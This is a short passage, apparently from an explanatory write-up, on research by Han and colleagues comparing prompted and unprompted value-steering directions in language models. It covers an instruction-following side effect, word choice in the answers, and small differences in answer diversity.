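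The prompted directions for different values also shared a component, which made models follow instructions better even on tasks unrelated to values. A model that expresses a value on request may therefore be following instructions as well as showing a value of its own, so a supply-the-option test should offer the missing option without telling the model to favour it.

Naming a value also made the answers slightly less varied. For achievement, common words in the answers included "work" and "project" when Han and colleagues used the unprompted direction, and "achievement", "growth" and "goals" when they used the prompted one. The difference in overall variety was small, with embedding scores of 0.563 for the unprompted direction and 0.549 for the prompted one. A user who asks for a missing perspective by name may still get a rather generic version of it.
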